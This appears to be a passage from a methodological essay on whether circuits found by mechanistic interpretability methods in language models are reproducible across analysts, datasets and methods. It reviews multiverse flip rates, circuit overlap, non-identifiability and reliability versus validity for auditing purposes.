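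A fixed computer program then turned each circuit into a statement of the kind that EU rules require developers of high-risk AI systems to document. Mahale avoided using a language model for this step because its own variation would have mixed with that of the circuits. The main version of the statement gives the part of the model where the circuit mostly lies (early, middle or late layers) and its extent (sparse, moderate or distributed). The 7,561 specifications divided as follows:

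| | Sparse | Moderate | Distributed | All sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early layers | 6.3% | 0.5% | 41.1% | 47.9% |
| Middle layers | 3.6% | 3.7% | 1.2% | 8.5% |
| Late layers | 28.5% | 8.7% | 6.5% | 43.6% |

The modal share, the fraction of specifications that lead to the most common statement, is 41.1%. The flip rate is the probability that two different specifications lead to different statements. If *n*(*c*) of the *N* specifications give statement *c*, then

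flip rate = 1 − Σ *n*(*c*)(*n*(*c*) − 1) / (*N*(*N* − 1))

The flip rate here is 73.2%. With nine possible statements, the maximum is about 89%, which would occur if all nine were equally common. By the same formula, the 89 conclusions that Breznau and colleagues collected have a flip rate of 55%, and the maximum for three possible conclusions is about 67%. Both flip rates are therefore a little over 80% of their maximum.

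The flip rate depends somewhat on how the statement is worded. Moving the boundaries between the size classes gave flip rates from 70% to 77%, and leaving size out gave 57%. Mahale also tested statements meant for a person affected by the model's decision, which focus on the part of the input that the circuit uses. The simplest of these, with only two possible answers, still flipped for 39.5% of pairs.

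### Large and small circuits

One of the two most common statements places the behaviour in early layers and the other places it in late layers, which Mahale regards as a contradiction. But the two statements describe circuits of very different sizes. The circuits ranged from 10 edges to 10,000, which is 31% of the graph. At each of the two largest sizes, 5,000 and 10,000 edges, every circuit led to the same statement. The totals imply that this was "early layers, distributed", in which case these 2,692 circuits account for about 87% of the specifications behind the most common statement. A researcher might report late layers after finding ten strong edges there, then report early layers after lowering the threshold until the circuit had 10,000 edges, even though the ranking of the edges had not changed.

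"Early layers" may not be a meaningful description of the largest circuits. Mahale explains that random circuits of 1,000 edges or more touch all 156 heads and MLP blocks, so they all produce the same statement. This implies that the program's output depends on which components appear, not on how many edges each one has. If each of the three bands covers four layers, a circuit that touches everything has 52 components in each band. "Early" would then depend on how the program breaks ties, the same kind of artefact that Sheng and Fu found in their lists of attention heads.

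Circuit size affects the overlap figures even more. The median Jaccard index between two circuits was 0.04, but in 47% of the pairs, one circuit was at least 25 times as large as the other. The index for such a pair can't exceed 0.04, even if the larger circuit contains all of the smaller one. The low median therefore mostly reflects differences in size, and it isn't comparable with overlaps between circuits of equal size.

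To correct for this, Mahale recalculated the flip rate using only pairs of equal size. With size also removed from the statement, the rate fell to 27.1%. This is the fairest single figure for disagreement about where in the model the behaviour lies, but it averages over very different cases. The next table uses the full statement and compares the discovered circuits with random circuits of the same size.

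| Edges | Specifications | Flip rate, discovered | Flip rate, random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 45% | 73% |
| 20 | 489 | 34% | 66% |
| 50 | 519 | 46% | 73% |
| 100 | 242 | 58% | 66% |
| 200 | 199 | 51% | 64% |
| 500 | 236 | 43% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 380 | 51% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 312 | 57% | 0% |
| 5,000 | 625 | 0% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0% | 0% |

About 40% of the equal-sized pairs come from the two largest circuit sizes, and there is no disagreement in those pairs, which lowers the average flip rate. Without them, the rate would be about 45%. That rate is more relevant to an auditor, because a circuit containing a third of the model's edges explains very little.

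Discovered circuits were steadier than random ones at every size up to 200 edges, so circuit discovery finds something systematic. From 500 to 2,000 edges, random circuits were steadier, but only because they touch nearly every component at that size and so tend to produce the same statement. When Mahale pooled all the sizes, random circuits looked steadier overall, with a flip rate of 68%. Among pairs of equal size, the average flip rate was 27% for discovered circuits and 42% for random ones.

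### Which choices change the statement

If every analyst had to use the same option for one of the seven choices, how much disagreement would be left? Mahale estimated this by comparing only specifications that share an option:

| Choice standardised | Remaining flip rate |
|---|---|
| None | 73.2% |
| Evaluation metric | 59.4% |
| Ablation | 70.1% |
| Discovery objective | 70.2% |
| Threshold | 70.7% |
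| Corruption | 70.9% |
| Prompt variant | 72.3% |
| Random seed | 73.1% |

The random seed hardly affects the results, so a developer who repeated the analysis on fresh samples of similar sentences would learn almost nothing about what another analyst would report.

The metric matters most in one of Mahale's analyses but has almost no effect in the other, which divides up the variance in circuit size. That analysis measures size as the logarithm of the number of edges, so going from 10 edges to 100 counts the same as going from 1,000 to 10,000. The interaction between ablation and corruption accounts for 78.8% of the variance, which means that an ablation's effect on circuit size depends heavily on which corrupted sentences the researcher pairs it with. Ablation alone accounts for 4.4%, the threshold for 4.1% and the metric for 0.7%. Most of the rest is residual.

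Part of the explanation is that a circuit's size can change without changing the statement it gives, and circuits of the same size can give different statements. Doubling a circuit from 5,000 edges to 10,000 leaves the statement unchanged, while 45% of pairs of the 10-edge circuits give different statements. Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues found a similar pattern in brain imaging in *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*. Some of their 70 teams reached different conclusions even though their statistical maps were highly correlated at intermediate stages of the analysis.

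The design of the grid suggests a second explanation. The metric has no part in ranking the edges, and only helps to decide afterwards how many to keep, or whether any circuit qualifies. The four metrics differed enormously in how often they ruled out every circuit:

| Metric | What it measures | Specifications discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | How much performance falls without the circuit | 0.3% |
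| KL divergence | How far the full output distribution changes | 63.0% |
| Logit difference | The right name's score minus the wrong name's | 67.9% |
| Sufficiency | How much performance the circuit keeps by itself | 77.9% |

Choosing a metric therefore also changes the mix of ablations and corruptions among the remaining circuits. The variance analysis separates the effects of ablation and corruption from the effect of the metric, but the flip rates do not, so some of the metric's apparent influence on the statement may come from which circuits were discarded.

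Mahale warns that a standards body guided by the variance analysis would standardise the ablation and remove almost none of the disagreement between statements. This is true of standardising the ablation alone, but the analysis attributes the 78.8% of variance to ablation and corruption together, and the published flip rates were calculated with only one choice standardised at a time. Ablation and corruption largely determine circuit size, and comparing circuits of equal size lowers the flip rate to 27%, so standardising both could plausibly help more than standardising the metric. This could be tested with Mahale's existing data.

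### How far the result carries

GPT-2 small is tiny by current standards, and the indirect object task is a narrow test of grammar. Mahale accepts that the flip rate could be higher or lower in a larger model. As of August 2026, Mahale had registered but not yet run a replication on Pythia-160m, with the same choices but three seeds instead of five. The results do not appear to be out as of early December 2026.

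Discarding 52% of the specifications is a more immediate problem. Comprehensiveness is the metric in 52% of those that remain, instead of the planned 25%, and in about 77% of the pairs that share a metric. The 59.4% therefore mainly describes analysts who all use comprehensiveness, and the rate might be quite different if a regulator required logit difference. Finding no circuit is also a result that an analyst could report. If "no circuit found" counted as a tenth statement, it would be the most common one, at 52%, and the flip rate would be 67%.

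Every option also counts equally, so the 73.2% is the chance that two analysts who pick specifications at random from the list would disagree. *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes* states the underlying assumption that all the analyses in a multiverse count as correct. Real analysts copy popular defaults, which should make them agree more often, but they also write their own code and make choices that no list includes. *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) cautions that a multiverse with many poorly justified options can hide a real effect, and that no multiverse is the "correct" one.

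Mahale describes the measured flip rate as a lower bound because the library lacks some defensible methods, such as a newer type of ablation. This doesn't follow, because adding methods would raise the flip rate if they led to new or rare statements but lower it if they mostly led to the most common statement.

Two defensible methods sometimes lead to different conclusions because they answer different questions, not because either is wrong. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) selected 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, as it answered questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' activations with values from other capital questions also had almost no effect, because these neurons have nearly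 the same activation whatever the question, typically varying by about 0.12 around a level of 2.53. The model relies on that steady signal, even though it carries no detectable information about any particular capital. One analyst could therefore correctly report that the neurons matter, and another that they don't distinguish between the questions.

The two interventions sometimes agree. When Yavuz gave a larger Qwen3 model questions that need two steps of reasoning, zeroing a different set of neurons did about as much damage as giving them values from another question. An analyst can't tell in advance whether the choice of ablation will matter, so the easiest safeguard is to run both.

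### Keeping what every analyst would find

One response to variation between analysts is to report only the circuit edges that remain when their choices vary. Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, tried this on feature circuits for short factual prompts in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. For each prompt, Parekh built one graph of features and pruned it with nine combinations of node and edge thresholds. Although only the thresholds differed, the overlap between the resulting circuits, measured by the Jaccard index, averaged just 0.33 in Gemma and 0.35 in Llama.

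Parekh paired strict limits on nodes with loose limits on edges, and the reverse, so that the combinations would differ. If each circuit had contained the next, the edges common to all of them would have been the smallest circuit, and combining them would have added nothing. The averages therefore show how much the choice of thresholds can change a circuit, not how much typical researchers disagree.

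The consensus circuit contained only the edges that all nine settings kept. It was about 40 times smaller than the nine circuits combined, yet its edges carried 81% of the total edge weight in Gemma's graphs and 89% in Llama's. When Parekh patched components from the consensus circuit, the model shifted towards a different answer 57% as far as it did with all the components from the nine circuits, compared with 20% for random components. But the best single setting for each prompt still beat the consensus on 44 of 50 prompts in Gemma and 14 of 20 in Llama. The consensus is a reasonable default because nobody could have known beforehand which setting would be best. It only reduces dependence on the choices that the researcher varied, which here were two thresholds.

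### The search for a standard metric

Researchers knew that measurement choices mattered before anyone counted flipped statements. In 2024, Miller and colleagues showed how much these choices affect a circuit's faithfulness score and found that they can make a good discovery method look bad. Three algorithms had appeared to miss parts of the known circuits in two tiny compiled transformers. The researchers who tested them had defined the correct circuits using zero ablation, but the algorithms ablated with values from other inputs. When Miller and colleagues used the same ablation for both, all three algorithms recovered the circuits perfectly.

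*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, responded to the lack of standard metrics by proposing two. Both start from a curve of faithfulness against circuit size, so that the result doesn't depend on one arbitrary cutoff:

- The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve. Higher is better.
- The integrated circuit–model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1. Lower is better.

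CPR and CMD can rank methods differently. Suppose one method's circuits have a faithfulness of 0.9 at every size, and another's have 1.2 because they leave out components that work against the right answer. The second method has the better CPR (1.2 against 0.9, where higher is better), but the first has the better CMD (0.1 against 0.2, where lower is better). *MIB* treats these as separate goals, since including components that help performance raises CPR, while copying the model accurately lowers CMD.

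Later papers have added more ways to evaluate circuits. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) reports CMD but criticizes it for ignoring whether a component helps or hinders the answer. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) adds a measure called "kill", the effect of patching the circuit itself, because other components may compensate when the circuit is gone. Seth and colleagues provide six checks instead of one score because changing the ablation can reverse the ranking of discovery methods.

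CPR and CMD make discovery methods easier to compare by averaging over many circuit sizes, so the comparison doesn't depend on one cutoff. But they don't determine which circuit an analyst should report, and a developer who monitors a circuit still has to choose one size. A panel of checks gives an auditor more information, but two analysts can weigh the results differently unless they agree beforehand on what would count as a failure.

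### Two explanations of the same networks

Analysts can also disagree because they look for different things, and testing a grid of settings would not reveal this. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) open their call for auditing standards, *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, with such a case, involving small networks trained to combine the elements of a mathematical group. One example is the group of all 120 ways to rearrange five objects. Given two rearrangements, the network must output the single rearrangement equivalent to doing one after the other.

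Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), concluded that the networks represent each rearrangement as a matrix, multiply the two matrices and compare the product with each possible answer. Stander and colleagues studied the same task and type of network in 2024 and proposed a different algorithm, based on sets called cosets, such as the 24 rearrangements that move object 1 to position 2. On this account, a neuron is almost inactive when the right answer belongs to a particular coset. Otherwise, it raises the scores of the answers outside that coset. Many neurons together single out the right answer.

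*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) found that both papers had described real properties of the neurons. Every network they examined had both the matrix-related pattern and the coset pattern. They proved that a neuron's response to one input has both properties exactly when it has a more specific structure, in which the matrices permute a small set of vectors. Neither earlier paper had identified this structure or fully explained how the neurons work together. Lan and colleagues describe the original findings as partly correct but not comparable because their methods differed. The mathematics suggests that the findings are more closely related than that, and that each paper gave an incomplete account of the same structure.

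Stander and colleagues supported their coset explanation with interventions on the network. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues repeated those interventions on a network for which that explanation could not be right, and the results still appeared to support it. The original experiments therefore could not have settled whether the explanation was correct. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues instead used a stricter test, which turns an explanation into a mathematical proof that the network answers at least a certain share of inputs correctly. A good explanation should lead to a proof that guarantees high accuracy and requires less computation than checking every input.

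They applied the test to 100 networks trained on the same rearrangement task. With the coset explanation, the guaranteed minimum accuracy was 0% for all of them. This shows that the explanation was not complete enough to support a guarantee, but does not refute it, because an overly cautious proof can also give 0%. The new explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks and took about a third of the time needed to check every input. It guaranteed nothing for roughly half of the networks, and inspection showed that many of these lacked the proposed structure.

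## Whether different circuits mean different mechanisms

The two explanations of the group networks looked like rivals but described the same structure. Two circuits with few edges in common might likewise be two views of one mechanism, and then much of the disagreement between datasets, settings and analysts would not matter. The argument goes like this:

1. Many different subgraphs of a model can carry out the same computation.
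2. Circuit discovery returns one of these subgraphs, and small changes in the data or method affect which one.
3. Disagreement about edges is therefore harmless, because every circuit describes the same computation.

### Copying common and rare words

The most detailed evidence for this argument comes from Bayat Makou and colleagues, who studied a copying task. The model reads five random words, a target word, ten more words and then the first five again. It should then output the target word. The words in each sequence came from one of four frequency bands, from rare to common in the model's training data, or from a control mixture of all four. The copying rule is the same in every band. For each of five Pythia models, the team ran ACDC on three datasets per condition, which gave 75 circuits.

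| Model size (parameters) | Overlap between bands (Jaccard) | Accuracy on own condition | Accuracy on other conditions | Share of accuracy kept by edges found in all five conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 0.76 | 42% | 39% | 71% |
| 160 million | 0.56 | 92% | 90% | 67% |
| 410 million | 0.43 | 96% | 95% | 53% |
| 1 billion | 0.47 | 93% | 90% | 45% |
| 1.4 billion | 0.37 | 88% | 86% | 14% |

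In the largest model, circuits from different frequency bands share about half their edges, yet they lose only two percentage points of accuracy when tested on another band. Frequency has little to do with the differences in structure, since the overlap between two circuits from the same band, found with different datasets, was only 0.01 to 0.03 higher than the overlap between circuits from different bands.

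An edge is left out of the common set if even one condition uses another route, which may be why the common edges seem to contribute little to performance in large models (last column). Edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model above 70 million parameters. The edges common to all five include most of a well-known copying mechanism, in which some heads attend to the previous word and others, called induction heads, find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what followed it. A smaller study of subject–verb agreement, with another 75 circuits, also found that circuits transferred well between bands.

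Bayat Makou and colleagues then tested the whole model without using any circuits. They copied the residual stream at the final position from a run on one input into a run on another. In the four larger models, the output followed the copied activations at least 94% of the time, and whether the two inputs came from the same band made almost no difference. However, this result is for the layer where the swap worked best, which was among the last four layers in each of those models. The model may already have computed its answer by then, in which case the swap reveals little about how it did so.

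### A task with two known mechanisms

To check that these tests can detect circuits that are not interchangeable, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt determines whether the model should copy a word from the prompt or ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table.

In six of the seven models that learned both rules, disabling the attention heads after the first layer damaged copying but not the memorised answers, and disabling the MLP blocks in those layers did the reverse. This showed, before any search for circuits, that the rules used different parts of the model. The usual procedure then detected the difference in all six models. Overlap was 0.79 between circuits for the same rule and 0.21 between circuits for different rules. Circuits for the same rule also transferred almost perfectly, while the edges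 particular to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

The procedure can therefore detect a large difference, such as that between a mechanism in attention heads and one in MLP blocks. But it might fail to distinguish two mechanisms that use the same edges at different word positions, because ACDC keeps or removes each edge at all positions at once.

### Limits of the transfer result

Bayat Makou and colleagues also report that "band-specific" edges help on other bands 81–97% as much as on their own. But these edges appear to be all those outside the common core, including edges that as many as four conditions share. Adding them to the core of the largest model raised accuracy by 0.76, which is the entire gap between the core and the full circuit, and the gain also equals the gap in the other four models. In a separate analysis, edges unique to one condition added almost nothing. The transfer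 test therefore supports the claim that whole circuits transfer, but not that the edges unique to each band are useful everywhere.

Circuits also transfer unevenly between frequency bands. In the largest model, circuits found on the two rarer bands scored 92% on common words, but circuits found on the two more common bands scored only 72% on rare words, where the full model scores at least 93%. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, since circuits for rare words are larger and contain most of the edges in the circuits for common words. Whatever the cause, an analyst with only the common-word circuit would have a much worse account of how the model handles rare words.

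The results also depend on how the circuits are tested. When everything outside the circuit was set to zero instead of to its values on corrupted inputs, the circuits in the three largest models fell to near-chance accuracy, so they work only when the rest of the model supplies realistic background activity. Testing whole components instead of edges raises accuracy. In the largest model, it raised the common core's accuracy from about 12% to about 97%. An analyst using that test would have thought the core was nearly complete and missed that there were several ways to complete it.

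Another discovery method may not return any of the subgraphs that can do the task. When EAP-IG had to select the same number of edges as ACDC, its circuits recovered only 2–15% of the full model's accuracy in the four larger models.

### Whether circuits make the same mistakes

If two circuits carry out the same computation, they should usually succeed and fail on the same inputs. Mahale tested this on the circuits from the multiverse analysis and found that pairs agreed on 60% of inputs about whether the answer was right. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

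κ = (*p*(*o*) − *p*(*e*)) / (1 − *p*(*e*))

Here *p*(*o*) is the observed agreement and *p*(*e*) is the agreement expected if the circuits' errors were unrelated. If each circuit is right on a share *a* of inputs, *p*(*e*) is *a*² + (1 − *a*)². Two circuits with 90% accuracy would agree on 82% of inputs by chance. An observed agreement of 82% gives a kappa of 0, 91% gives 0.5, and 100% gives 1.

Mahale found 60.3% agreement, but chance alone would produce 59.7%, so kappa was only 0.015. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not functionally interchangeable. This would be a serious problem for the defence, but there are three possible objections.

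Many of the circuits are weak. A third of them have only 10 edges, and the smallest circuits choose the right one of two names about 51% of the time, which is close to chance. Circuits that can't do the task are not alternative versions of the mechanism that does it. This explains the low kappa among small circuits, but it doesn't support the defence, because these circuits met the threshold in a defensible analysis and an analyst might have reported them.

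**Kappa is unstable when accuracy is high.** The best group of circuits was right about 95% of the time, and two circuits with that accuracy would agree on 90.5% of sentences by chance. Suppose each makes five errors in 100 sentences. If they share no errors, they agree on 90 sentences and kappa is −0.05. If they share two, they agree on 94 and kappa is 0.37. Small disturbances from ablation could decide which sentences each circuit gets wrong, so circuits with a low kappa here could still share a mechanism.

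Neither objection applies to circuits of intermediate accuracy, which make enough errors to compare but still perform better than chance. Mahale reports that kappa stayed between 0.016 and 0.047 at every circuit size, so the problem seems to affect these circuits too.

**The circuits may not have been tested on the same sentences.** The five random seeds and two prompt variants in Mahale's grid give ten sets of prompts, so only about a tenth of pairs would have the same set. Mahale does not explain how the analysis matched sentences for the other pairs. If it matched them by their position in each list, even identical circuits could have a kappa near zero. Recalculating kappa only for pairs with the same prompts would settle the question.

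The copying study doesn't provide strong evidence of matching errors either. In the four larger models, pairs of circuits agreed on 78–93% of inputs. But these circuits were right 88–96% of the time on average, so they would agree on about 79–92% of inputs even if their errors were unrelated. Bayat Makou and colleagues emphasise that pairs from different word-frequency bands agreed as often as pairs from the same band. This suggests that word frequency makes no difference, but it doesn't show that any two circuits fail on the same inputs.

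The two studies may therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. In both, circuits with similar accuracy could be making largely unrelated errors. But the circuits in the copying study are much more accurate, and when two of them are right, both have picked the same word from the model's whole vocabulary. So they are interchangeable on most inputs, but perhaps not on those where one of them fails.

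### Different features, similar interventions

Researchers also use circuits to change a model's behaviour, and an intervention may still work when the circuit behind it changes. *CircuitSteer* (Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues, 2026) builds circuits from the features of sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. *CircuitSteer* averages the directions of the selected features in each layer to get a steering vector, then adds it to the residual stream to make a behaviour less likely.

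Resampling the example prompts gave toxicity circuits in Gemma-2-2B with an edge overlap of 0.77 and sycophancy circuits with an edge overlap of 0.58. The steering vectors were more alike, with cosine similarities (1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions) of 0.90 and 0.97. Their effects on behaviour were also nearly the same.

Averaging accounts for part of this gap. If all the features pointed in unrelated directions, the cosine similarity between the averages of two equally large sets would equal the share of features the sets had in common. The overlap in features implies a share of about 0.92 for toxicity and 0.77 for sycophancy. The toxicity vectors are no more similar than we would expect from their shared features, but the sycophancy vectors are more similar than expected, which suggests that the replacement features pointed in similar directions to the ones they replaced.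 Both comparisons use only two resamples of one model.

Another experiment on sycophancy shows that the effect can also disappear. Saadatinia and colleagues compared the original circuit with two kinds of replacement:

| Change to the example prompts | Edge overlap | Vector similarity | Reduction in sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.070 |
| New random split of both sets of prompts | 0.22 | 0.77 | 0.073 |
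| New contrast prompts from the same domain | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.014 |

The edge overlaps are almost equal, but one replacement kept the whole effect and the other lost 80% of it. An auditor who knew only that the circuits overlapped by about 0.2 could not have predicted which replacement would keep the effect.

### Several perfect explanations of a tiny network

The competing circuits described so far might all be imperfect estimates of one correct circuit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues examined networks small enough to rule that out. One network computes exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. It has only four possible input combinations and two hidden layers of three neurons each, so the researchers could test every combination and list every candidate circuit.

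They found non-uniqueness at every stage:

- Several circuits reproduced the network's output without error.
- A single circuit had several consistent interpretations.
- More than one algorithm matched the network's internal states perfectly under intervention.
- A single algorithm matched in several different places.

Two algorithms can always give the same answers but use different intermediate steps. For example, one algorithm for exclusive-or checks that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. Another checks whether the first is true without the second, or the second without the first. Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they have the same goal and level of simplification but describe different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places.

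This non-identifiability depends on the tests an explanation has to pass, so a stricter test might eliminate some of the candidates. Adding more examples could not eliminate any, because the researchers had already used all four.

### Two circuits with 4% overlap

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, make a similar claim about GPT-2 small. They started with DiscoGP, which uses gradient descent to learn which edges to keep. After finding one circuit for the indirect object task, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges. They evaluated each circuit with all edges outside it set to zero, which is a demanding test.

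The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared only 96, for a Jaccard index of 4.1%. Both ranked the right name above the wrong one on every sentence. Chen and colleagues describe the overlap as close to chance, although two random circuits of these sizes would share only about 46 edges. They found similar pairs for eight other tasks, most of them somewhat less accurate.

A search designed to avoid overlap can show that such circuits exist, but not that ordinary discovery would return them. Chen and colleagues also repeated ordinary searches for the same task:

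| Method | What varied | Average edges per circuit | Edges in every circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiscoGP with overlap penalty | Starting point and penalty | 929 | 11 |
| DiscoGP | Starting point | 987 | 20 |
| Edge Pruning, trained to pick the right name | Starting point | 320 | 35 |
| Edge Pruning, trained to match the full output | Starting point | 499 | 226 |
| ACDC, values from other inputs | Order of heads within a layer | 353 | 174 |
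| ACDC, zero ablation | Order of heads within a layer | 2,195 | 302 |

DiscoGP's circuits vary greatly even without the penalty. But counting only the edges common to all 20 runs makes any two circuits seem more different than they are. An edge with a 90% chance of appearing in each run has only a 12% chance of appearing in all 20. Together, the 20 circuits found without the penalty contained 6,560 different edges, whereas 20 random sets of the same size would contain about 15,000, so the circuits overlap much more than they would by chance.

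The results for Edge Pruning, which also learns which edges to keep, suggest that circuits vary partly because they have to reproduce so little of the model's output. More circuits can meet a looser target. Nearly half of the circuit's edges appeared in every run when it had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word, but only about a tenth did when it just had to score one name above another.

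Chen and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. To a first approximation, each edge adds something to the model's final scores. GPT-2 small has so many possible sets of edges that different sets are bound to have nearly the same total, and small differences don't matter if the right name is well ahead. This is a good reason to expect many accurate circuits, but it also suggests that some could be accurate by coincidence, without corresponding to anything the full model does.

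### Three edges that seem replaceable

The low overlap also understates the importance of the shared edges. The 11 edges that appeared in all 20 of the penalised circuits scored over 90% by themselves. Chen and colleagues reduced these to three edges, which run from the input to the first MLP block, from there to the value input of one attention head in the second-to-last full layer, and from that head to the output. A circuit with only these three edges gave the right name 86.7% of the time.

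The three edges may do the task in a very different way from the circuit that Wang and colleagues described. They include no query or key input, so the words can't affect where the head attends. In Wang and colleagues' analysis, this head lowers the scores of the names it attends to. If it lowered a name's score each time the name appeared, the repeated name's score would fall twice and the correct name would end up with the higher score. Chen and colleagues do not test this explanation, but if it is correct, similar accuracy would not show that two circuits use the same algorithm.

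Chen and colleagues then removed the edges from the full model:

| Edges removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any one | 99.8–99.9% |
| Any two | 31.3–31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

Chen and colleagues are right that no single edge is indispensable, but the model depends on the three edges as a group. Removing two of them makes the model favour the wrong name on most sentences. An analyst who removed only one at a time would wrongly conclude that none of them mattered.

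They argue that even the group is replaceable. When they banned all three edges, DiscoGP found no circuit with more than 80% accuracy on the whole task. But it found accurate circuits after they split the sentences by whether the right name came first or second. This is weak evidence of an alternative mechanism, because splitting the task also makes it easier. If the right name always comes first, a circuit that favours the first name will always be right. Testing each circuit on the other order would reveal such a shortcut.

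### Sampling noise and non-identifiability

Two circuits can differ because researchers used too few examples or because several circuits fit equally well. In the first case, larger datasets should make the circuits converge, since sampling noise in an edge's average score halves when the number of examples quadruples. But if several circuits meet the criteria perfectly, as in the exclusive-or network, no amount of data will identify one of them as correct.

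The differences between circuits in the copying study probably reflect both noise and equivalent routes. To save memory, Bayat Makou and colleagues gave ACDC 256 examples in the two smallest models, then 128, 96 and 64 as the models grew. The lower overlap in larger models could therefore come partly from smaller samples, not only from more equivalent routes. Keeping only the edges that at least two of the three runs selected raised accuracy by about five points, which also suggests that individual runs contain noise. Repeating the largest model's analysis with 256 or more examples would help separate the two causes.

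Convergence would not prove that the circuit is unique. EAP-IG gives every edge a definite score, so with enough data it will settle on one set of top edges even if many other sets work equally well. Researchers who always use the same method may therefore see near-perfect agreement even when other circuits exist. To find out whether they do, researchers would have to look for them with different methods or a search like that of Chen and colleagues.

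### Retrained models and retrained dictionaries

A developer who updates a model has some reason to hope that its mechanisms are more stable than its circuits. In 2024, Tigges and colleagues tracked circuits in Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters over 300 billion tokens of training, using the indirect object task and sequences such as consecutive numbers. Individual attention heads gained and lost their roles, but the overall algorithm stayed the same. Bayat Makou and colleagues point out that this study compared whole heads and did not test whether the structural changes affected function.

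Later research partly supports the pattern. Trott's previous-token heads were more consistent in when they emerged than in where they emerged. In the copying study, the induction mechanism appeared in models of different sizes, although the exact edges varied. Other results show that the algorithm can also change. Many of the 100 group networks lacked the structure that Wu, Jaburi and colleagues found in others. In the two-rule task, seven small transformers that differed only in random seed learned both rules, but one of them failed the test for separate mechanisms. Whether a mechanism persists should therefore be checked after each retraining.

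Feature dictionaries add another source of variation, because retraining a sparse autoencoder on the same model can produce different features. Paulo and Belrose found that only about 30% of features in large dictionaries had a match when they changed the training seed. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, found much more agreement with a dictionary of 15 features that describe types of reasoning step. They trained it five times on one 7-billion-parameter model and paired up the features across runs. On average, 93.3% of the pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.7.

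The small dictionary is more repeatable partly because it makes broader distinctions. Its few features describe whole sentences and have to capture the largest differences between them. A large dictionary can divide the same activity in many ways. An auditor may therefore have to choose between a coarse feature that reappears when the dictionary is retrained and a specific one that might not. If a circuit is built from features, a feature's absence from the second dictionary doesn't show that the model has stopped using the mechanism.

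### What the defence protects

The defence works best for claims about function. Suppose the developer claims that a small part of the model can reproduce its refusals on a stated set of requests. The second team's different circuit doesn't contradict that claim if both circuits pass an edge-level test on the same requests. A claim that the model uses one mechanism for common and rare phrasings needs more evidence, because two circuits could reach similar accuracy through different algorithms. The developer would have to test each circuit on the other's inputs, compare their errors and intervene on their internal steps.

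The defence undermines the claim that the 400 edges *are* the refusal mechanism. If another set of edges would have done as well, the developer has found one sufficient set, and calling it the mechanism implies that it is the only one, which nobody has tested. The same applies to a named head or feature that appears in one circuit but not the other.

The defence also does not support a claim that disabling the circuit will stop the behaviour. If the alternatives are independent, disabling one should leave the others working. But removing a whole circuit often does stop the behaviour. In the copying study, removing a circuit reduced accuracy to zero for 69 of the 75 circuits and to less than 0.5% for the rest. When Chen and colleagues removed either of their two low-overlap circuits, accuracy fell to about 46%, even though more than 90% of the other circuit's edges were still in place. The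 other circuit works in isolation but did not work as a backup, perhaps because the edges that both circuits use are essential or because the rest of the model interferes with it.

Those results come from removing hundreds or thousands of edges at once. An intervention on a deployed model would usually be smaller, to avoid damaging other abilities. The three-edge experiment shows how misleading small removals can be. The developer therefore has to test the exact intervention on the full model, and also test combinations of edges that seem unimportant when removed one at a time.

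## Why a stable finding can still be wrong

If EAP-IG overestimates an edge's importance, running it again on the same prompts repeats the mistake and produces an identical circuit. Repetition tests reliability but not validity, which is the degree to which a measurement supports the interpretation put on it. Even if new data, methods and analysts all produced the same refusal circuit, an auditor would still need different evidence to judge whether it was correct.

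### How reliability limits validity

Test theory links the two ideas through the attenuation formula, which *A standard for test reliability in group research* traces to the psychologist Charles Spearman:

r(X, Y) = r(T(X), T(Y)) × √(ρ(X) × ρ(Y))

Here r is a correlation, T(X) and T(Y) are the true scores behind measurements X and Y, and ρ(X) and ρ(Y) are the reliabilities of those measurements. Neither the correlation between the true scores nor ρ(Y) can exceed 1, so X's correlation with any other measurement cannot exceed √ρ(X).

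In the invented study of edge scores, using one dataset and one method gave a reliability of 0.25. Those scores can't correlate above 0.5 with any other quantity, such as how much refusals fall when a researcher cuts each edge. If that quantity were also measured with a reliability of 0.25, the maximum correlation would drop to 0.25. Using ten datasets and ten methods gave a reliability of 0.83, which raises the maximum to 0.91 if the other quantity is measured without error.

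High reliability raises the limit on how valid a finding can be, but it doesn't make the finding valid. For example, a researcher could assign a random number to every edge in a model's computational graph, write the numbers down and read back the same ones each time. The numbers would still be unrelated to whether the model refuses a request.

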